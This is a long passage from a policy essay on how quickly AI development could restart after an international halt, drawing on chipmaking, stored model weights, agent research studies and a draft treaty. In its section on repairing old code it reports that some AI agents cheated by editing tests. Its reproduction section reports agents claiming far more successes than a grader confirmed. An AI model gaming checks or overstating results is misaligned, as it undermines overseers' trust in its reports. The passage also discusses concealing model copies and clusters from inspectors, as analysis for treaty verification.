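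The missing training method was backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate whether to raise or lower each weight. All large language models depend on it. Several people found it independently. Engineers working on control problems had used close relatives of it in the early 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general calculation in 1970, without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis and later proposed using it for neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun had each found it by 1985. It became famous only in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* what a network could learn with it.

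The written record of backpropagation survived throughout, but for more than a decade it helped almost nobody. A published method is useful only to people who know that it answers their question, and few people in the 1970s had that question. This slightly supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's doubt that an archive alone would bring a technology back. The repeated discoveries of backpropagation are stronger evidence against them. The method applies ordinary calculus, which thousands of people in other fields were using all along, so anyone who took up the problem had a fair chance of solving it again.

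The lean years are a poor model of a halt to AI, though. Research never stopped completely, and researchers had little practical know-how to lose, since the networks of 1969 were tiny and nobody had run one across thousands of chips. When interest returned, computers were far better because the rest of the computing industry had kept improving them for other purposes.

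## Chipmaking in Arizona and China: the tacit skill beneath AI

The lean years of neural networks did not harm the computer industry, but a halt to AI today might. Frontier models train on thousands of advanced chips, and one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes most of them for designers such as Nvidia. A chip factory, or fab, builds billions of tiny switches on a disc of silicon called a wafer, through hundreds of steps of coating, printing, etching and cleaning. A small fault in one step can ruin chips and lower the yield, which is the share of finished chips that work. Finding the fault can take months. Anyone with access to a training program can copy it in seconds, but a fab's recipe is only useful to people who have the right machines and can keep them working together.

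### Bringing workers from Taiwan to Arizona

In 2020 TSMC announced that it would build a fab in Arizona and start production there in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed the start from late 2024 to 2025. Its chairman, Mark Liu, blamed a shortage of workers who knew how to install equipment in a chip factory (Shilov, *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*, 2023). He also said that costs were higher than in Taiwan (Caixin, *TSMC Delays Arizona Chip Output to 2025 on Worker Shortages*, 2023).

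TSMC responded by sending workers from Taiwan to install machines and train local workers. It confirmed that it was sending hundreds, and Quartz cites a Japanese press report of a task force of more than 500. TSMC had also sent American recruits to its Taiwanese fabs to learn the work, many of them for a year or more. Peter Wennink, then head of the Dutch equipment maker ASML, was not surprised by the shortage. He says in EMSNow's *TSMC delays US chip fab opening, says US talent is insufficient* that people in only a few places, mainly Taiwan and South Korea, had spent the past couple of decades refining the skill of building fabs.

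TSMC had its own documents, its usual suppliers, plenty of money and no reason to keep secrets from its own factory. It still needed people who had done the job before, much as the laser builders in Collins's study did.

TSMC also had a motive to blame the workforce, because it wanted visas for its Taiwanese staff. Arizona's building unions accused it of using the shortage as an excuse to bring in cheaper labour. The delay was also shorter than the company had announced. *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) dates the start of mass production to the last quarter of 2024, roughly as originally planned. In January 2025 the chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that the yield was comparable to that of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, though he gave no figure. The Arizona site made a profit of about $514 million in 2025, its first full year of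 mass production. In July 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that the first fab was still increasing its output.

TSMC is building its later overseas fabs faster. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that the company took up to three years to build its first American fab, but has since cut the time it needs to build one abroad from about six quarters to four or five. The article attributes this to growing experience with local suppliers, regulations and project management. Some of the early trouble therefore came from working in an unfamiliar country, a problem that a company restarting a fab at home would not face.

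TSMC expects mass production at its second Arizona fab in the second half of 2027, earlier than its previous target of 2028 but later than the 2026 date it gave in 2023. It has since raised its planned American investment to $265 billion, according to *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026).

The Arizona case suggests that a company can move chipmaking skill to a new place within a few years if it can draw on an experienced workforce elsewhere. That workforce would no longer exist after a long worldwide closure of chip plants.

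### Intel's rule of copying everything

Even moving a process between factories in the same company can go wrong. In the 1980s the American chipmaker Intel found that performance dropped every time it moved a new technology from development into manufacturing. Yields fell and then recovered, forming a U on a graph, and Intel (1998) recalled in its technology journal that the problem became known as the "Intel U". Engineers took each move as a chance to buy newer machines or improve the recipe, so every factory had to discover and fix its own faults. For one generation of chips, matching the original plant's yields took about a year.

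Intel's solution was a rule called "Copy Exactly", which required a new factory to copy everything that might affect the process unless that was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming benefit. In a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme, an Intel executive recalls that all the factories had the same equipment, air conditioning, floor tiles and paint. When he proposed the rule to a meeting of 21 people, he told them they could vote on it but that he had enough votes to overrule them.

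The rule covered the diameter of every pipe and the number of bends in it. Even if an engineer could show that a different pump with fewer bends in the line kept the pressure the same, the rule still forbade it. The new arrangement might work on the day of the test and behave differently as the parts aged or the weather changed. Intel had learned that air pressure could affect its chips, and the length of a cooling hose had once had a catastrophic effect. It had no particular reason to think that the paint mattered, but it could not tell in advance which details did. The makers of Fogbank had the same problem but didn't know it.

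Intel reported that its new factories then matched the original plant's yields from the first wafers. When something went wrong, engineers had only a short list of differences to check. In one case they took a week to find a typing error in a recipe, and they thought the search would have taken many weeks under the old system. These accounts come from Intel, which was proud of the method, but they give a plausible reason for the improvement.

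Copy Exactly lets people reproduce a process they don't fully understand, so recording details such as pipe bends and hose lengths before a factory closed could help preserve its technology. But the method worked at Intel because the original plant was still running. Engineers from both sites inspected both production lines and compared their measurements, and suppliers still sold the same parts. If the last advanced fab had closed twenty years earlier, engineers building a new one could check their work only against records, and would have to find substitutes for any parts that nobody made any more. Copy Exactly is also meant for copying a finished process, not developing a new one. Intel lost its lead to TSMC in the late 2010s, when it struggled to develop its next generation of chips.

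### China's attempt to build an EUV machine

The hardest machine to replace would probably be the one that prints the finest patterns on the wafer. Printing with light is called lithography, and the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which they make by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second. Ordinary lenses would absorb the light, so extremely precise mirrors direct it onto the wafer. Only ASML sells these machines, which weigh about 180 tons and cost around $250 million each. The company had a working prototype in 2001 but says that getting from there to commercial chips in 2019 took nearly two decades and billions of euros.

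The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China, which is now trying to build its own. Most of what outsiders know about the attempt comes from a Reuters investigation, which Daily Sabah carried as *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Much of the investigation relies on unnamed sources.

| What Reuters reported | Basis |
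|---|---|
| A laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025; it produces EUV light but had made no working chips | Two unnamed people |
| Former ASML engineers built it, some of them working under false names | The same two people |
| The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but 2030 is more realistic | The same two people, and others close to the project |
| China offered semiconductor experts working abroad signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000 | Government policy documents |
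| A team under Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, filed eight EUV patents in 18 months | Patent filings |
| No customer in China has ever bought an EUV machine | ASML |

The unnamed sources said that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The project also buys second-hand parts from older ASML machines. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together, and a camera at each desk records their work. The recordings could preserve some skill that nobody has put into words. But the project keeps its teams isolated from each other, as the Soviet bomb project did, which makes it harder for them to learn to work together.

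The veterans could bring only what ASML's staff knew. The prototype's main weakness is reportedly its optics, because the German company Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors and the Chinese researchers have struggled to obtain anything as good. Jacobs argues in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality* that the know-how is spread across ASML's network of suppliers and research partners, so nobody could steal it as a single set of plans. Jacobs also calls the prototype nonfunctional, whereas Reuters' sources say that it generates EUV light. According to both, it had not made a chip.

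By October 2026 there was still no report of one. Jo (2026) reported in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that a Chinese startup, Langdao Silex, had unveiled an EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. The company claims an output of just over 15 watts, but a commercial machine needs roughly 500, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China could manage a one-off demonstration but probably not mass production within a decade. In The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, he points out that Nikon and Canon, the Japanese firms that once dominated lithography, never succeeded with EUV.

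China began its recruitment drive in 2019. If the project makes its first working chips between 2028 and 2030, it will have taken nine to eleven years, with help from veterans and real machines to take apart. That is far longer than DeepSeek took to match o1, partly because China is building a whole supply industry under export controls, while DeepSeek could use chips others had made. Hardware matters so much to reversibility because a restarting AI company could probably retrain its programmers much sooner than a country could rebuild its chip industry.

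Unlike the Chinese team, ASML would have its own drawings and would not have to hide if it tried to restart production after a long halt. But its retired engineers would be older, and it would also need its hundreds of suppliers to have survived.

### What a halt would do to chipmaking skill

The argument that AI's perishable knowledge lies in hardware depends on whether the advanced fabs stay open. If a halt closed them, the people who run them would scatter, as weapons designers would if their laboratories shut. Suppliers with no other customers would close too. Within a couple of decades, a country that wanted new chips might have to relearn much of the process, even with good records.

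If training large models were banned, TSMC would lose a great deal of business, but its fabs would keep running and their staff would stay in practice. Its customers also want chips for smartphones and other computers, and The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027* lists both among the products the company plans to make in Arizona. The skills most at risk would be those used mainly for AI chips, such as stacking fast memory and joining it to the processor.

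A halt might also freeze chips at the current generation but let production continue. Operators would keep practising their skills, but the engineers who develop new processes would lose their main practice, as weapon designers did after 1992. A treaty that limited AI chips directly could have any of these effects, depending on what it let the fabs keep making.

AI would still be possible even if all EUV skill were lost, because older, cruder deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can also make chips for it. TSMC used them to make Nvidia's A100, the type of chip on which Meta trained OPT-175B. Chinese manufacturers use them to produce fairly advanced chips by printing some layers several times, which costs more. China may now be able to make the machines as well. In July 2026 a single unnamed source told Reuters that a state-owned company had begun mass-producing them, according to The Straits Times'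 *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. A restart that relied on DUV-made chips would need more chips and more electricity for the same training run, which would make it slower and easier to notice.

### How long existing chips would last

AI development could resume soon after a halt without a working fab, because the existing chips would still be there. Estimates of how long chips last vary widely, partly because some measure when chips break and others when owners stop wanting them.

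The shortest estimates of an AI chip's lifespan are one to three years. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* attributes this range to technical analyses but cites an unnamed Google architect, who thought that heat and electrical stress would destroy heavily used chips within three years. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the claim to an anonymous investor's social media post, which quoted what was probably a paid interview. Goedecke counters with Google's statement that some of its AI chips were still in full use after eight years, and a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired an A100 server. Both companies have an interest in long-lived chips, but they own the machines they describe.

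The best failure records come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analysed 19,319 of its graphics chips, the type of chip now used for AI. Over the machine's life, 1,127 chips had one recorded kind of failure and 3,093 had another, so at most about 22 percent had either. Many of these failures were memory errors, which do not always end a chip's useful life. Chips in the hotter upper part of each cabinet failed more often.

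Newer chips draw more power and may wear out faster. SpaceDaily reports an annual chip failure rate of 9 percent, citing a Meta study of its Llama model. That figure was apparently extrapolated from a training run of less than two months. If the rate held and nobody could repair the failed chips, 62 percent would still work after five years and just over half after seven. Technicians can return some failed chips to service, though.

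Developers normally replace AI chips before most of them break, because better ones are on sale. Epoch AI looked at five types released since 2017 and found that developers last used them for a frontier model between 2.3 and 4.5 years after release, with a median of 3.9. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that an owner retires a chip once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output is worth. If a halt stopped better chips from arriving, old ones would stay worth running for longer, provided somebody was still allowed to use them.

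A country that resumed within five years could therefore expect most of its chips to work, and perhaps half or more would still work after seven or eight years. Chips that had been switched off and stored carefully would probably last longer, though no large AI fleet has been stored this way. The country's engineers would also need working power supplies, cooling and network equipment. After twenty years it would almost certainly need new chips, and the time to restart would depend on whether anyone had kept making them.

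## Stored weights and AI agents: skill that does not retire

Working chips would be of limited use after a long halt if nobody remembered how to train a model on them. The uninvention argument assumes that a skill is lost when the people who have it retire and die. That was a safe assumption about bombs, since a stored warhead doesn't contain instructions for building another. It is less safe for AI, because today's models can already write, run and repair much of the code that trains other models.

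### A stored warhead and a stored model

Warheads age, so specialists have to keep inspecting them and replacing parts. The disk that stores a model's weights will also fail eventually, but anyone can make an identical copy of the file on a new disk first. Y-12 needed about two years in its new plant to make usable Fogbank again, whereas a computer can copy a model with hundreds of billions of weights in a few hours, and the operator doesn't need to understand what the numbers mean.

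A short digital fingerprint, called a hash, can confirm that a copy is exact. A program runs every bit of the file through a fixed series of calculations to produce a number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing a single bit gives a completely different number, and with a good method nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. Somebody who knew nothing about AI could check a file in 2066 against a fingerprint from 2026. The fingerprint does not show whether the model is any good, but the owner can find that out by running it, whereas American warhead designers have had no explosive tests to rely on since 1992.

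| | Stored warhead | Stored model |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing | Parts deteriorate and specialists replace them | The file stays the same if somebody moves it to new disks |
| Copying | A factory has to build another | Any computer with enough storage can make an exact copy |
| Checking | Experts judge from inspections, simulations and old test data | A program compares fingerprints, and the owner can run the model |
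| Use | Once | As often as the owner's chips allow |
| Help in making a successor | Engineers can take it apart | Engineers can study it, train it further and give it some of the work |

The file leaves out most of what its makers knew, including the text the model learned from, the training code, the failed experiments and the reasons for their choices. Nobody can tell from the weights alone which documents the developers filtered out, or why they lowered the learning rate halfway through a run. Companies are not publishing this information either. According to the newsletter *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture, training data or methods of its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models. A thief with the files could work out the size and most of the architecture, but would have to guess at much of the rest.

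A team that had kept a model's weights could make progress without all of this by training the existing model further. DeepSeek made R1 this way, starting from an ordinary language model. The missing information matters more to a team that wants to train a larger model from scratch.

### Old code that no longer runs

A file of weights is useless without software to run it, and that software needs maintenance. A typical AI program relies on dozens of other programs, whose maintainers change or remove functions every year, so it can stop working even if its own code stays the same.

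In 2022 Andrej Karpathy tried to reproduce a network for reading handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and his colleagues had described in 1989. They had written it in Lisp, using a simulator that LeCun and Léon Bottou described in a French paper. Karpathy could barely read that paper, and he rewrote the whole program with modern tools. The original images were lost, so he made substitutes from a later collection. His network was about as accurate as the original. The published description was still good enough to rebuild the network from after 33 years, but the network was small, with fewer than ten thousand weights, and Karpathy is one of the best-known experts in the field.

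The code for AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current approach to AI, came closer to being lost. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025) announced the code's release and long-term preservation. eWeek's *Revolutionary Code in AI History is Now Open Source* reports that a curator spent five years negotiating with Google, which had bought the company that owned the code. Before the release, the versions of AlexNet on the web were reconstructions from the paper.

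More systematic tests suggest that much newer code often fails. Shulepov (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, took 39 cases from published research code and tried to run the checks that came with it. Only 13 cases gave a usable result at first, and 24 did after limited repairs. Shulepov had also changed one detail in each case, such as the random seed or how the program divides its data. The checks detected 2 of the 23 changes that made a real difference to the program.

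The sample is small, and such a change does not necessarily spoil a result. But a restored program can run without errors and still do something different from the original. The workers who revived Fogbank had a similar problem when their modern cleaning methods removed an impurity that nobody knew was needed.

*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) describes an attempt to reproduce 90 known bugs in neural network programs. The researchers succeeded with 49. Minor changes were usually enough to make the code work with newer software, but some programs needed a complete rewrite, and two bugs depended on versions of Google's TensorFlow software that the researchers could no longer install. Data can become unavailable even sooner. *An Explorative Study of GitHub Repositories of AI Papers* (2019) reports a test of four popular programs from the previous year. Three worked, but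 Google Drive's rules prevented the researchers from downloading the data for the fourth.

An archivist could avoid many of these failures by storing each program with all the software it needs. Otherwise somebody has to repair the program, and AI agents can now do some of that work. An agent is a model that can run programs, look at the results and decide what to do next without waiting for a person. In *RepoRescue*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five agent systems on 193 programs that passed their own tests with the software of their day but failed with current versions. The programs were not specifically for AI. The best agent system got 51.8 percent of them to pass again, compared with 14.5 percent for a conventional updating tool.

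Some agents cheated by editing the tests. After Lin and colleagues removed those edits, four of the five systems had repaired only 20 to 24 percent of the programs, and the fifth just under 50 percent. Only 22 of the 34 abandoned programs that passed the tests after a repair worked in realistic use.

The weights will probably stay usable longer than the training code. Running a finished model takes a known series of multiplications and additions, and a good programmer with a description of the architecture could write new software to do that on an unfamiliar chip. Training code has many more parts, and a fault in it may not show up until after weeks of expensive computing.

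### What agents can do when somebody sets the goal

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same engineering task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

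The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speedup in real training. Comparing the models with each other and with a person is more informative. Anthropic also keeps an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, which was 26 percent in August 2026. Anthropic produced both measurements itself, and it sells the models they cover.

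One of Anthropic's examples is closer to the skill that the OPT logbook recorded. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic thinks this would normally have taken two or three days. This is a single success that the company chose to publish, but finding such faults is much of what experienced training engineers do.

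Outsiders have tested whether agents can repeat published research, which is closer to what a team would have to do after a halt. In one test, CORE-Bench, agents receive a paper's code and data and must reproduce its results. Their success rate rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code works, so Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, chose 100 papers from a large machine learning conference according to what their authors had released. The agent had to reproduce one main result within a set tolerance, with limited computing.

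| What the authors had released | What the agent had to do | Papers the best agent reproduced | Similar position after a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run the model and measure the result | 41% | A company that kept everything |
| Code and data | Train the model again | 27% | A company that deleted its weights |
| No code, though the data was public | Write the program from the paper | 15% | A newcomer with only the literature |

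For the strongest agent, the gap between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the gap between having everything and having no code probably isn't. Good archives would therefore help an agent, much as they would help a person. Some failures came from the kind of decay described above, even though the papers were less than a year old. Several of one agent's attempts failed because software packages were not available for the type of processor in the laboratory's machines, though a stronger agent rebuilt a missing package itself.

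Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the leading agents might do considerably better. But the agents they tested succeeded in only one of 48 attempts on the most demanding papers, whose experiments were still tiny by the standards of a frontier model. Those agents used about 6 percent of the computing time available for those papers, so more chips alone would not have helped.

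In a much larger exercise in the summer of 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to try to reproduce 2,226 papers from another conference. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) asked them to publish their failures and simplifications along with their results. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that an automatic judge confirmed at least one claim in 51 percent of the papers and counted 266, or 12 percent, as fully reproduced. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Participants chose which papers to try, so these figures are not a clean success rate, and a failure may be due to a flaw in the paper.

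Reproducing a paper takes some judgement, because its authors always leave things out. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to exercise that judgement. They removed figures from 100 well-known papers and gave an agent one hour and a fraction of one chip to run an experiment that would produce a missing figure. If the full experiment was too big, the agent had to find a smaller one that still tested the same claim. Their agent, Faraday, practised on 242 of these tasks. It has 27 billion weights and passes the programming to GPT-5.5, a much larger model.

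Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 alone and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73 percent of machine learning tasks, and on 60 percent of tasks from scientific fields it had not practised on. Its average lead on the unfamiliar tasks was only 6 to 8 percent. Another AI system did the scoring, though the researchers checked its scores against rankings by 20 human experts. If the result holds up, an AI system can learn some of the craft of filling in a paper's gaps through practice, and that craft can then be stored in a file. MacKenzie and Spinardi assumed that such craft could pass only from person to person.

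### Choosing questions and judging results

The evidence is weaker when nobody tells the agent exactly what to aim for. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips and web access. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model for tables of data can detect that new data differs from its training data. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

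The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after small and unconvincing tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and the reviews identified many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

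Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement on a smaller scale. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the work had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time. The models therefore seem to be improving, but their suggestions still fall well short of researchers'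 good choices.

AI agents may be worse at machine learning than at other subjects. *Reconstruction* (2026) tests whether a model can recover the idea of a paper from the list of works it cites. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro both scored lower on machine learning papers than on papers from any of the five other fields.

Agents have done better on open problems when people gave them a way to score results. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who spent about a week on it. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

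### A tutor for a team with no veterans

Suppose a country halts AI development for forty years but keeps a capable model from 2026, along with papers and code. By the end of the halt, none of its engineers has ever trained a large model. An archive would help them only if they knew what to look for, and few researchers knew to look for backpropagation when it went unused in the 1970s. A model, however, can start from a vague description of a fault and suggest what to check. It has probably learned from many of the public logbooks and guides, and a company could train it on private ones before the halt.

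The model would still lack whatever nobody had recorded, but the unrecorded part of the craft may be shrinking. An agent's commands and results are all in writing, so its owner can keep a complete record of what it tried, while a retired weapon scientist's notes cover only what he thinks to mention. As agents do more of the work, more of the craft is written down without special effort.

The agents' weakness in choosing research questions would matter less to this team than to a company at the frontier, because the team would start by repeating what people had already done, with the goal and the old test scores to guide it. Agents are best at this kind of work. The loss of experienced people would matter more if the team tried to go beyond the models of 2026, which would need original research.

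Even repeating an old training run takes some judgement, though. Engineers must decide whether a small trial is a good guide to the large run, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were bad at a similar decision. A beginner would also struggle to notice when the tutor was wrong. In the RECLAIM tests, agents reported success in 128 attempts, but the grader confirmed only 73. One agent reported 43 successes and had 10 confirmed. The grader was also a model, Claude Sonnet 5, and it agreed fairly well with human graders, so a second model could catch many of the first one's mistakes.

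The developer may also have limited what a model will do. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it has made its newest models less effective at helping with frontier AI development, including the software for large training runs. Such limits might slow down a customer, but a government that had the weights could remove any restriction in the surrounding software and could probably remove the rest with further training.

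Ben Cottier guessed that even a well-funded team copying GPT-3 needed a few people who had trained large models before. AI agents in 2026 can plausibly supply a good part of that experience, which could cut the time a team of capable programmers needs from years to months. None of these studies tested whether agents can do this. A fair test would resemble the Nth Country Experiment, giving chips, an archive and an agent to a few programmers who had never trained a language model.

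A retained model would be less help in a chip factory. It could search records and suggest causes for a low yield, but people would still have to install the machines and keep them working.

### Why nobody can prove that the last copy is gone

All of this help depends on somebody still having the weights. If every copy of every capable model disappeared, a new team would have to rely on papers, code and whatever its older members remembered.

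A company that restarted AI development after deleting its models might find that its engineers remembered less than expected. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main software in May 2026, and one employee said they had not written any code for about five months. Engineers who hand over this work lose practice even if development never halts. The more they rely on models, the more actually deleting those models would slow a restart.

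Proving that every copy has been deleted is harder. Inspectors could check South Africa's uranium declaration against the enrichment plant's records, because a plant can produce only a limited amount of material. Copying a file uses up nothing, so the records of a training run show that a model once existed but not how many copies there are. A disk with a model on it can also be stored without using electricity or giving off radiation.

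Fingerprints are little help in the search. They can identify an exact copy once an inspector has found it, but encrypting the file or changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint. Inspectors would also have to check every storage device in the country, including those holding military and commercial secrets, which no government is likely to allow.

A leading model also exists in many places, because its developer keeps backups, training checkpoints and working copies in the data centres that serve customers. An inspector can watch the company erase the disks it declares, but cannot tell from this whether an employee or a foreign spy copied the model the year before. For models with public weights, such as DeepSeek's R1, there is no complete list of who has a copy. And if a rival has distilled the model into its own, the rival's model will keep some of the original's ability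 after the original is deleted.

Anthropic says that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. A stored file of model weights is even easier to hide, since a large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power. Running a hidden model also takes chips, though far fewer than training it did, so inspectors would have a better chance of finding the machines than the file.

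An unverified promise to delete models could leave the honest parties worse off. They would lose their models, and their engineers would lose the skills they had stopped practising, while a cheat would keep a model that could teach those skills indefinitely. This is the case of unequal decay, in which the cheat's lead lasts longest. Negotiators would be safer assuming that any party that once had a capable model still has a copy, and estimating its restart time from the chips it could gather.

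## A proposed treaty to halt AI development, and how fast it could be undone

If negotiators cannot be sure that every copy of a model is gone, they would have to control something else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, 2025) proposes a treaty that controls chips, large training runs and research. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until somebody knows how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues think learning how could take decades.

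The United States and China would lead the coalition, and either could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is worried enough to sign such a treaty yet, and that many of their own numbers are best guesses. The draft is still useful for assessing reversibility because it specifies what each country would give up and keep.

### What each term takes away

The draft measures clusters of chips in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

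| Term | What it takes away | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Practice in the largest runs | Existing models and code |
| Approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Secrecy and untried methods | Medium-sized runs with approved methods |
| No more than 10²³ FLOP of further training for an existing model | Large improvements to saved weights | The weights |
| Registration of every cluster larger than 16 H100s | Secret use of large clusters | The chips, which may go on running existing models |
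| Tracking of new AI chips, and possibly a cap on output | Unrecorded chips and stockpiles | Working fabs and their operators' skill |
| No research into more capable general AI, cheaper training or better chips | New methods, publication and teaching | Old papers, research on specific uses of AI, and what people remember |

The limit on training runs leaves engineers plenty of room to practice. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so repeating it would be illegal, but GPT-3 took only about 3 × 10²³, which is within the limit. With the approval of American and Chinese inspectors, a company could repeat a run like Meta's OPT-175B and keep a team of engineers in practice, including in dealing with hardware failures. But the skill of making tens of thousands of chips work together would fade.

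The limit on further training, 10²³ operations, looks weaker. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running models whose weights are already public, but they think governments can prevent large modifications. They calculate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The same chips would pass the limit in about ten weeks, and their owner would not have to register them.

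Governments would have 120 days to bring all clusters above the 16-chip cut-off under inspection. Scher and colleagues think searchers could find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. At the speed they assume, a hidden cluster of 100 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. The 16-chip cut-off is a compromise. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk three months before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) put it at eight. The draft would let the coalition lower it later.

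The research ban is the only term that works directly on people's skill. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research, so experienced researchers would have no legal way to train successors, which is the kind of hiatus MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. Inspectors would interview former researchers and track where they worked. The draft estimates that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, which is few enough to follow. Even so, Scher calls verifying this ban one of the plan's weak points. A few people with ordinary computers could look for a better training method and leave very little evidence for an inspector to find.

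### A simple account of restart time

A restart consists of several tasks that people can work on side by side, followed by a last step that has to wait for all of them. Let *M* be the time needed to assemble materials and equipment, which for AI means chips and power. Let *P* be the time needed to find or train people, and *K* the time needed to get the records into working order, including data and code. Let *B* be the time for the last step, which is the training run for an AI model, and production and assembly for a bomb. The reconstitution time is then

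*R* = max(*M*, *P*, *K*) + *B*,

where "max" picks out the slowest of the three tasks. Speeding up any other task makes no difference.

The table applies this to a state rebuilding a few simple bombs and to a country training a frontier model again. All figures are illustrative and in months. Only the 120 months for rebuilding a chip industry is based on a source. Scher and colleagues say a country might need "a decade or more" if the existing chips and their supply chain were gone.

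| | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs, with fissile material and plants gone | max(60, 12, 6) + 12 = 72 | max(72, 36, 6) + 12 = 84 | max(96, 72, 12) + 12 = 108 |
| Bombs, with material in storage | max(6, 12, 6) + 12 = 24 | max(12, 36, 6) + 12 = 48 | max(24, 72, 12) + 12 = 84 |
| AI, with fabs still making chips | max(1, 3, 1) + 4 = 7 | max(1, 12, 3) + 4 = 16 | max(1, 36, 12) + 4 = 40 |
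| AI, with chip production stopped | max(1, 3, 1) + 4 = 7 | max(24, 12, 3) + 4 = 28 | max(120, 36, 12) + 4 = 124 |

If a state has given up its fissile material, the loss of skill doesn't lengthen the total time in this example, because engineers can train while others build the plants. If the material is in storage, as it is in South Africa, the total time depends on how long it takes to regain the skill, and it more than triples over forty years.

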